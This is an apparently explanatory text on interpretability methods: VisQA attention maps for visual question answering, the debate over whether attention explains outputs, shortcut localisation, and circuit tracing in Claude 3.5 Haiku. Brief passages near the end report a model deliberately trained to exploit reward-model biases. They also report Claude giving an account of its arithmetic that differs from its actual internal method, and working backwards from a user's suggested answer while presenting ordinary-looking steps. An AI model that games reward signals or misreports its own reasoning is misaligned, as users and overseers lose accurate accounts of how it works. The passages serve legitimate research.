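| Objects updated from words | 5 | 20 |
| Words with words, after each exchange | 5 | 20 |
| Objects with objects, after each exchange | 5 | 20 |

The network computes its answer from the final vector of the marker at the start of the question. That vector belongs to the language stream, so any image information the network uses must first enter that stream.

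### The k-number

VisQA summarises each of the 136 attention maps with a k-number. The k-number of one row in a map is the smallest share of items that covers 90% of the row's attention.

Suppose a word can draw on ten objects. If two of them have weights of 0.7 and 0.2 and the other eight share the remaining 0.1, the first two already cover 90%, and the k-number is 20%. If all ten have a weight of 0.1, it takes nine of them, and the k-number is 90%. A low k-number therefore means focused attention and a high one means that the head roughly averages everything. (One figure caption in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* has this the wrong way round, although the text of the paper has it right.)

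A map has one row for each item that the head updates, and the user chooses whether VisQA summarizes the rows' k-numbers by their minimum, median or maximum. This choice can hide differences between rows. If a head focuses its attention for three words out of ten, with k-numbers of 10%, and spreads it for the other seven, with k-numbers of 90%, the median is 90% and the head looks useless. The minimum is 10%, which alerts the user to the focused rows.

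The k-number does not depend on which items receive the attention. A head that links "knife" to the knife and one that links "knife" to a banana can have the same k-number, so the user still has to open the map.

### From a row of images to a single head

VisQA starts with a row of images, ordered by how likely their questions are to expose a bias. As in GQA-OOD, a bias is expected to show up on rare answers, so images with a high ratio of rare-answer to common-answer questions come first. The order depends only on the dataset, so it doesn't show whether a particular network is biased.

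After the user picks an image and a question, the main view shows the network from left to right, with one rectangle per head. Each rectangle's colour shows which of four bands the head's k-number falls in, and the bands are narrower at the low end so that focused heads stand out. The five highest-scoring answers appear next to this, along with how common each is for that kind of question.

Selecting a head opens its attention map. Hovering over a cell of the map outlines the corresponding object in the photograph, and clicking the cell shrinks every head that links that word and object only weakly. The user can then find a head that connects, for example, the word "shorts" to the shorts in the photograph without opening the maps one by one. Another panel shows the head's k-numbers across about 1,500 questions, both overall and by the operations the questions require, so the user can see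 whether the head is always focused, never focused, or focused only for certain tasks.

The user can also type a new question or prune heads and run the network again. In one example, the network correctly answered "mirror" to "Is this a mirror or a sofa?" but answered "no" to "Is there a mirror in this image?" for the same image. "Mirror" is the right answer to the first question in 85% of cases in the dataset, and Jaunet and colleagues take the contradiction as a sign that the network relied on how common that answer is. This check is a version of the edited-question test and can be done without attention maps.

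A comparison view subtracts the attention maps of two runs. When the question changed from "Is the train blue?" to "Is the train red?", one head linked the colour word to different boxes. It linked the box of a blue train to "blue" but not to "red". The two questions must differ in only a few words, or the rows and columns of the maps no longer correspond.

### The missing knife

These views can be used together, as with the earlier question about whether the knife is in the top part of the photo. The network wrongly answered "yes", and the answer panel showed that this was not the usual answer to such questions.

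Jaunet and colleagues next displayed the detector's boxes, none of which was labelled as a knife. They then searched the heads that connect the two streams for one that linked the word "knife" to a sensible object. The head they show spread its attention over many objects, mostly fruit, and they found no better one.

The list of boxes had already revealed the problem, and the attention maps mainly confirmed that the network had not found the knife some other way. The paper acknowledges that neither explains why the network answered "yes" instead of "no". A builder could confirm that the missing box caused the error by adding a correct box by hand and running the same network again. The group instead trained a second network that never misses an object.

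### A network with perfect vision

This second network has the same design but receives its objects from human annotation. It is given the true box and class of every object in the picture, including objects the question is not about. The version used for the later transfer also receives attributes such as colour.

The perfect-vision network correctly answered about 80% of questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network. The 20% figure presumably covers only the rarest answers, because the ordinary network scored above 40% under GQA-OOD's usual, broader definition of rare.

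*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* tested whether questions with rare answers involve objects that are harder to detect, by counting how often the detector's boxes overlapped the required objects by at least half. They did so for 75.8% of the objects needed for rare answers and 77.1% of those needed for common ones, so the two rates are practically the same. The detector therefore misses about a quarter of the required objects in both cases. The ordinary network can often make up for this with a statistical guess, but only when the answer is common.

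This strengthens the case that poor vision causes much of the apparent bias. It is weaker evidence that the perfect-vision network reasons, because GQA's questions and answers come from the same annotations that this network receives. The perfect-vision network therefore has a different and easier task than the other network. If its input already contains "banana: green", it can answer a question about the banana's colour by looking up that entry, without having to deal with shadows, overlapping fruit or an ambiguous shade.

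### Attention patterns by question type

*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* found three kinds of attention head in the perfect-vision network. Some nearly always focused on a few items, some nearly always averaged, and others, which the paper calls "bimorph", did either depending on the input. The bimorph heads were mostly absent from the ordinary network.

The paper then grouped the questions by 54 operations, such as "filter colour" or "verify size". Most questions that require a choice between two values produced focused attention in certain heads. Questions about the location or the weather, which depend on the whole picture, tended to produce spread-out attention. When a question required choosing a colour, three of the four bimorph heads in one layer became focused and the fourth averaged.

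To compare the networks as a whole, the paper described each question by 80 k-numbers, one for each head in the five layers where the streams exchange information, and projected these onto a two-dimensional map. Questions with similar operations formed clusters for the perfect-vision network but were much more mixed for the ordinary network. Randomly pruning heads gave a matching result. As more heads were pruned, the perfect-vision network's accuracy fell sooner on questions that required verifying something or combining two conditions with "and" than on questions that required filtering or choosing. In the ordinary network, the effect of pruning seemed unrelated to question type.

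The paper interprets this as a network adapting its reasoning to the task, but a shortcut can also depend on the type of question. To output "yellow" for every banana, a network has to recognise that the question is about the colour of a banana, and its attention could well differ from that for a question about size. The two networks' accuracy on rare answers distinguishes them more convincingly. The attention patterns are compatible with reasoning, but to be evidence of it, they would need to be compared with those of a network known to use shortcuts on perfect input.

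### Transferring the weights

The perfect-vision network has no practical use because it needs human annotation for every photograph, so the group tried to transfer what it had learned to an ordinary network. They initialized the ordinary network with the trained weights and continued training with the detector's output. Only the first vision layers started from random values, because the two kinds of input have different formats.

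The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without large-scale pretraining on images and text.

| Network | Pretraining | Rare answers | Common answers | All GQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 42.9 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Transferred | no | 48.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary | yes | 47.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Transferred | yes | 48.3 | 55.2 | 57.8 |

Without pretraining, the transfer raised accuracy by 5.6 points on rare answers and 6.0 points on common ones, so the relative gap between them hardly narrowed, from 15.4% to 14.4%. The network improved overall, but there is little evidence that it became less biased.

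With pretraining, the gain on rare answers shrinks to 0.8 points, which is eight or nine of the 1,063 questions. *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a different pretraining dataset. Without pretraining, transfer raised rare-answer accuracy from 42.9% to 48.2%, nearly the same gain as before. With pretraining, accuracy went from 47.5% to 47.1%. Pretraining and transfer seem to provide much of the same benefit, so transfer alone is unlikely to help a pretrained network with rare answers.

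Some of what the network learned from perfect input carries over to real input. When the group gave the perfect-vision network the detector's predicted classes, without further training, it scored 58.8% on the validation data, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary network. Retraining only the vision layers raised its score to 61.7%, and retraining everything raised it to 66.3%. In the knife example, the transferred network linked the word "knife" to two boxes labelled as handles, which belonged to the only knife in the picture, and correctly answered "no". In another photo, the detector had labelled a fork as a knife, but the transferred network still linked the word "fork" to it.

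Kervadec and colleagues also tried to teach the steps directly, by training a network to predict each question's program as well as its answer. These programs come with GQA and list the operations required and the words and objects each one applies to. Predicting only the list of operations did not help. Rare-answer accuracy on the validation data was 46.5%, compared with 46.9% for a network that predicted only answers. Adding the words each operation applies to and how the operations depend on each other gave 47.3%. Accuracy rose clearly, to 49.9%, only when the network also had to predict which objects each operation applied to. This fits the earlier finding that vision was the main obstacle. Combined with the transfer, but without pretraining, the method reached 48.8% on the test data, 0.6 points more than the transfer alone.

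### Pruning heads by type

To see which heads the perfect-vision network depends on, the group pruned all heads of a given type at once. A pruned head still passes on information but gives every item the same weight. In the earlier example of a word that draws on a banana, a bowl and a table, pruning would change the weights from 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to a third each.

| Pruned heads | Accuracy (%) |
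|---|---|
| None | 91.5 |
| Objects with objects | 91.4 |
| Objects updated from words | 68.1 |
| Words updated from objects | 52.8 |
| Words with words | 37.9 |

*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* reports that pruning hardly affects the first two types of heads and concludes that most of the reasoning takes place in the language stream. The first claim holds for the heads that mix objects with objects, but pruning the heads that update objects from words lowers the score by 23 points. Unless the table contains a misprint, the network needs the question to influence how it represents the objects.

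The language stream still appears to matter most, though this is partly due to the network's design. The network computes the answer from a vector in that stream, so pruning the language heads affects the answer directly, which the paper conjectures is the cause. The network also has more language heads than heads of other types. If the paper pruned all of them, it replaced 56 maps that mix words with words, but only 20 in each direction between words and objects.

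The network manages without focused attention between objects, even though many GQA questions are about spatial relations. This may be because each object's input already contains the position of its box, so a word that has attended to both the fork and the bowl could have the information to compare their positions.

### "Both" and "and"

Pruning is more useful for finding shortcuts when the builder has a specific suspicion. In a trial of VisQA, outside experts tested the transferred network on a photo with a pizza and no knife. It wrongly answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", although it correctly answered "no" to "Are there knives in this image?". When the experts swapped the two nouns, the answer changed to "no". The network seemed to check only the second noun.

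The head filter showed that the word "and" received almost no attention in the language heads, while "both" received focused attention in 19 of them. After pruning these 19 heads, the network answered "no" in either order. Jaunet and colleagues then tested the same change on all 34 questions in their evaluation data that contained "and":

| Network | Original order | Nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
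| All heads | 62% | 64% |
| 19 heads pruned | 76% | 74% |

This is the right kind of follow-up because it replaces an impression from a single picture with a count, but the sample is very small. The increase from 62% to 76% of 34 questions means 26 correct answers instead of 21. Even if pruning corrected five answers and spoiled none, five changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go in the same direction one time in 16. With the nouns swapped, the gain is only three questions. The group also chose the 19 heads after looking at a failure that may be among the 34 questions. If it is, an improvement on that question was guaranteed.

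Two simple checks would have made the result more convincing. One is to prune 19 other language heads at random, many times, and count how often accuracy rises by as much. The other is to measure accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes". When a question asks whether two things are both present, the answer is "no" if either is missing, so pruning could fix many of the failures just by making the network output "no" more often, without improving how it processes "and".

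The totals also don't show whether the network usually ignores the first noun. Accuracy was nearly the same with the nouns in either order. This could mean that the order made no difference, or that swapping the nouns corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. To find out, a builder would need to count the questions whose answers changed.

### Whether attention explains an answer

VisQA appeared during a dispute about whether attention weights explain a network's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or compare two sentences. Most were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then use a single attention layer to compute a weighted sum of the resulting vectors.

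They reasoned that if attention explains an output, words with large attention weights should also be important by other measures. They measured each word's importance by how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input (the gradient) and by how much the output changes when the word is left out. They compared these rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the seven classification datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.79.

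A natural explanation for the difference is that, in a recurrent network, the vector for "was" also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight on "was" may really pass on information from "waste" a few words away. This problem is at least as serious in a transformer, where every layer mixes information between items again. In the last layers of the network in VisQA, a word's vector can contain information from the whole question and many objects.

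Their second test was whether changing the weights changed the output. For one negative film review, they found weights that emphasised completely different words but gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. However, changing the weights did change the output for patients whom the network classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in the medical notes are decisive.

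Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose the vectors of three words would contribute 4, 2 and 0 to a score if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. A heatmap of the first set of weights would highlight the first and third words, while a heatmap of the second set would highlight only the second word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results of the first test but objected to the second. A trained part of the network computes the weights, and the other parts learn to work with it. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce them. Attention might also be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

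They proposed stricter tests. First, they trained networks whose attention weights were always equal. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as ordinary ones, so attention could hardly explain much there. They then trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's outputs while using different attention, by minimising

*L* = TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*ᵦ) − λ KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*ᵦ)

where *ŷ* is the output, *α* the attention weights, *a* the adversary and *b* the original network. TVD and KL measure how different two sets of probabilities are, and λ determines how much the training rewards different attention.

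Finally, they used the attention weights of both networks to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the adversary's weights identified the important words as well as the other network's did, they should guide the simpler network equally well. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Dataset | Full network, learned weights | Full network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
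|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The learned weights were a good guide on all four datasets. The adversary's weights were much worse on three, and on both review datasets they were even worse than equal weights. They worked well on the anaemia dataset, partly because the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's.

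Learned attention does contain information about which words matter. But the adversaries also succeeded at their main task, and on the film reviews one reached the normal F1 score with attention nearly as different from the original's as the measure allows. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the network produced its output. A builder checking for shortcuts needs a faithful one, because an attention map that links the word "banana" to the banana in the image looks plausible even if the network ignores the banana's colour.

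### Repairs to attention maps

Later researchers mostly tried to make attention more faithful instead of settling the argument. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs, including training that makes attention sparser and a correction for the length of the value vectors. The correction matters because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. An item with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds less (0.07) than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 (0.2), but the attention map would show the first item as more important. The paper also cites an objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when there are methods designed to measure importance.

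Another repair multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in that weight. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test of this by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and observed how soon the network's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with gradients predicted the important words better than rankings based on attention alone. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) applies the same idea to models that process images and text. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies the rest by the attention weights, averages over the heads and combines the layers. A link then appears on the map only if the head used it and it supported that output.

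*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the dispute and cites work concluding that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. It also notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Those experiments used small recurrent networks, so they don't settle how faithful a given transformer's attention maps are.

### What pruning can settle

VisQA avoids some of these problems because its users can intervene in the network as well as inspect it. If pruning a head changes the answer, the network's output for that question depended on the head's focus. Attention maps cannot show this causal dependence.

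Pruning a head in VisQA resembles the equal-weights test by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wanted to find out whether a task requires focused attention. They trained a network with equal attention weights from the start, so its other parts could adapt. In VisQA, the other parts of the network were trained with the head intact. Pruning it may give them an input unlike any they have had before, and the answer may change because of this general disturbance rather than the loss of what the head specifically contributes. Comparing the result with the effect of pruning other heads of the same type would help to separate these two causes.

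An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Another head may pass on the same information, in which case the answer would change only if both were pruned. The averaged vector may also contain enough information about the relevant object for the network to give the same answer.

Most importantly, a head can be necessary for a shortcut. When asked "Is the person wearing shorts?", the transferred network correctly answered "yes", a rare answer to that kind of question. In the first layer that updates objects from words, heads strongly linked "shorts" to the shorts and "person" to a woman. Pruning all four heads in that layer changed the answer to "no", the most common one. This fits the experts' suggestion that the network gives the most common answer when it can't match words to objects. But a network that answered "yes" whenever the detector listed any shorts, even on a different person,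 would need the same heads. To rule this out, the builder has to test the network on a photo in which someone else is wearing the shorts.

In another photo, the detector missed a hair dryer, and the network answered that the woman was holding a remote control, which isn't among the ten most common answers to the question. Several heads linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". Pruning those heads changed the answer to "cell phone", which is more common but also wrong. The heads therefore influenced the answer, which seems to have been based on related objects. This kind of error is neither reasoning nor a simple preference for common answers, and its source would have been hard to find without the maps.

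### Newer vision-language models

The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 are much larger, and most have no separate object detector. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, converts image patches into tokens, and a language model processes these together with the text.

VisQA's main view is impractical for large models. The full LXMERT, with 12 heads per layer instead of four, has 408 attention maps by the same count as above, and Jaunet and colleagues expected larger networks to run out of screen space. A newer model with 32 layers of 32 heads each would have 1,024 maps. If its input had 600 image tokens and 50 text tokens, each map would have up to 422,500 cells, compared with 360 for a map that connects 36 objects to a ten-word question. Users could still filter the heads by k-number. However, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that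 in several modern vision transformers, outlier tokens with no obvious meaning dominate the attention maps. If one such token gets 90% of a head's attention, the head has the lowest possible k-number and VisQA would recommend it for inspection. The paper suggests using attention maps only as qualitative pictures, and measures a token's influence by removing it.

Large attention weights are also a poor guide to which heads matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared each head's attention to the image with a measure of its contribution to the answer, and found no significant correlation in any of the models it tested. When it blocked the text tokens one at a time, only the tokens that indicate whose turn it is to speak and the last token before the answer had a marked effect. In such a model, a builder who looks for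 a link between the word "knife" and the knife in the image, as in VisQA, might find none even though the model uses that part of the image.

Image tokens present a similar difficulty. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images and measured which image tokens affected the output. The tokens with a strong effect were not consistently on the object that the question was about. One likely reason is that the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a token from the corner of the image may represent something in the middle. An attention map over the photo would then highlight the wrong place, and a builder could mistake this for a shortcut based on the background.

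Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was told not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use it, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both.

Typing altered questions works as well with these models as it did in 2021, and anyone with access to the weights can still prune heads. But if two heads might substitute for each other, a model with 1,024 heads has over 500,000 pairs to test, so a builder needs another way to choose which pairs to test.

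The check that exposed the missing knife is harder to repeat because there is no list of detected objects to inspect. A builder can partly make up for this by replacing the image with an accurate written description and asking the same question. If the answer becomes correct, the fault probably lies in the model's vision. But the description can allow new shortcuts, as the number codes for colours did in the ARC puzzles.

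## Tracing concepts and reasoning steps inside networks

Pruning can show that an answer depends on an attention head, but not what information the head passes on. To find out, researchers try to identify the concepts that the numbers inside a network represent, such as a hospital token or the state of Texas. A builder who has located a concept can check whether it lies on a path from the input to the answer, then change it and see whether the answer changes. The concept may be a spurious feature or an intermediate step that the task requires.

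### Neurons that respond to a spurious feature

Individual neurons are the obvious place to start. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, introduced the neuron spurious score, or s-score, for the neurons just before the classification layer. It measures how much of a neuron's response to an image comes from a known spurious feature. For neuron *i* and image *j*, an attribution method called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap, and a threshold reduces this to a set of strongly highlighted pixels, *b*ᵢⱼ. A mask *m*ⱼ marks the pixels that belong to the spurious feature. The score is the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the mask, averaged over *N* images:

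*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ |*b*ᵢⱼ ∩ *m*ⱼ| / |*b*ᵢⱼ|

If a neuron highlights 1,000 pixels in each of two images, with 800 inside the mask in the first and 600 in the second, its score is 0.7. Whether that is high depends on the size of the mask. If the mask covers the background behind a bird and fills 70% of the pictures, a neuron that highlighted pixels at random would also score about 0.7.

One of the datasets, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions. In its training set, coloured calibration patches appear beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons that scored above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those that scored below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. The rest highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

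To test the network, Le and colleagues inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, and it got only 37% of these right. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised this to just 40%. Two other corrections worked much better, DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, and PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network.

| Correction | Accuracy on the worst group (%) | Average s-score |
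|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0.40 |
| DFR | 71 | 0.39 |
| PruSC | 73 | 0.18 |

DFR and PruSC gave almost the same accuracy with very different s-scores, so the score is a poor guide to how strongly the output depends on the patch. It measures where neurons respond, but the last layer can give those neurons little weight or offset their effects against one another. A vision transformer had an average s-score of only 0.23 and no clear group of patch neurons, yet it relied on the patch even more than ResNet-18 did, and its accuracy on the worst group was 16%.

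In a further experiment on ResNet-18, Le and colleagues left out the benign images with patches and removed connections that the network didn't need for the remaining images. Afterwards, the patch made little difference to accuracy. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the removed connections had also helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

### Where in the network a shortcut arises

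In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a shortcut can be found in one particular layer, using three planted cues. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the cue was a handwritten digit blended into a corner. In Waterbirds, it was the background. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, it was the person's gender.

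They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained it on two versions of the data. In the clean version the cue was useless, and in the skewed version it matched the label in over 99% of the images. They then trained networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data, all in parallel so that the blocks could adapt to one another. Two quantities describe the first *i* blocks:

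encoding(*i*) = error(all skewed) − error(first *i* clean, rest skewed)

forgetting(*i*) = error(first *i* skewed, rest clean) − error(all clean)

All errors are measured on clean test images. Encoding is high if later blocks can't easily learn the shortcut once the first *i* blocks have learned from clean data. Forgetting is high if the first *i* blocks have lost information that later blocks would need. The table shows how much each block adds to encoding and forgetting in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, as a percentage of the total increase in error that the skewed data causes.

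| Cue | Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner | encoding | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Digit in the corner | forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Background | encoding | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Background | forgetting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Gender | encoding | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
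| Gender | forgetting | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature and later layers mostly forget the relevant one. Whether the spurious feature is encoded early depends on what it is. The network encodes the digit early but gender mostly in the fifth of six blocks, probably because gender is more abstract.

"Forgetting" is also a strong word for what happens in the last block. The skewed data raised DeiT-Ti's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.4% to 17.5%. Training only the last block on clean data removed about four fifths of that increase. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept most of the relevant information, which helps explain why DFR works.

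No single block accounted for the shortcut. When one block of DeiT-Ti learned from skewed CIFAR-10 data and the other five from clean data, the error hardly rose, and the six increases together came to about 3% of the total. The pattern varied between architectures. The method needs a clean counterpart of the skewed data, so it can't discover the cue, but it can help a builder decide which layers to retrain once the cue is known.

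### From neurons to features and graphs

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces neurons with a larger set of artificial units called features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Between its attention layers, a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each item's vector separately. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the MLPs. At layer *l*, it reads the vector *x*ₗ and computes feature activations *a*ₗ. It then estimates the MLP's output *y*ₗ from the features of that layer and all earlier layers *k*:

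*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ*a*ₖ

*E* and *D* are tables of trained weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the difference between *ŷ* and *y* plus a penalty for active features, so that only a few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or word fragment). To label a feature, a person reads the texts that activate it most strongly and checks which output words it makes more likely.

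The researchers then trace one answer to one prompt as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and substitute the active features for the MLPs. "Error nodes" supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and the attention weights stay fixed at the values they had in the original run. For that prompt, the substitute's output is exactly the same as the original's.
2. They compute how much each feature *s* contributes directly to each later feature *t*. This is *A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, the activation of *s* times the weight of the connection. If two features have activations of 4 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, they contribute 2 and 3, for a total input of 5.
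3. They draw the result as an attribution graph. The nodes are features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the edges are the contributions.
4. A program prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. A person explores the rest in an interactive display, where clicking a node brings up its connections and example texts. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the person also groups features with similar roles into "supernodes".
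6. To test the resulting hypothesis, the researchers suppress or activate features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but a model could instead have memorised "Austin" as the usual continuation of similar sentences.

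The graph contained the intermediate step. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features then activated "say Austin" features.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group instead led to completions that were not capitals. Both results are consistent with the model finding the state and the kind of answer separately and then combining them.

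The most persuasive test replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not explain this change, because "Dallas" was still in the prompt.

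However, the graph also had direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the shortcut operated alongside the two-step path. Suppose the two-step path adds 5 to the score for "Austin" and the direct link adds 2. If no other answer scores above 1, either path alone would produce "Austin", and we can't tell from the correct answer which one the model needed. The swap shows that the features for the state can determine the answer, but not how much the direct link contributed in the original run.

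A similar mixture appeared in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cater to the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to the reward-model biases promoted this answer, but ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, promoted it more strongly through direct links. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak path can therefore change the result, so a path's share of the total contribution is not a reliable measure of its importance.

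### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows that an unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the sum along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate is accurate to within five, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

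Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place, while the path for the answer's size stayed mostly intact. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the account of the circuit is incomplete.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph. In another example, the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

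Whether the internal method counts as reasoning depends on how well it works for new combinations. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in different kinds of text. In one list of citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, and the feature helped it output 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This reuse fits Bottou's idea of operations that a system can combine in new ways, and it would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

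### Familiar names

Another example looks more like a shortcut. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to "can't answer" features. These are active by default in conversations, but features for well-known people suppress them. For Michael Jordan, they were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

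They then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have used the familiarity of the name as a sign that it could answer. This usually works because models tend to learn more about people whose names occur often in their training data.

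Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions needed activations far above normal. The researchers therefore think they found only part of the mechanism.

### Errors and gaps in the graphs

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute without error nodes for a smaller, 18-layer model. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. The test set excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

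Error nodes make the two models' outputs match for the prompt under study, but the models may still respond differently to a change. The researchers tested this by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A direct connection between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

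Some agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues usually hold the activations in a range of layers at their changed values, so effects within that range must match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

The number of steps in a graph partly depends on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path with seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a chain, possibly present in the original model, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. A builder should therefore test whether an intermediate concept affects the answer rather than rely on counting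 the nodes along a path.

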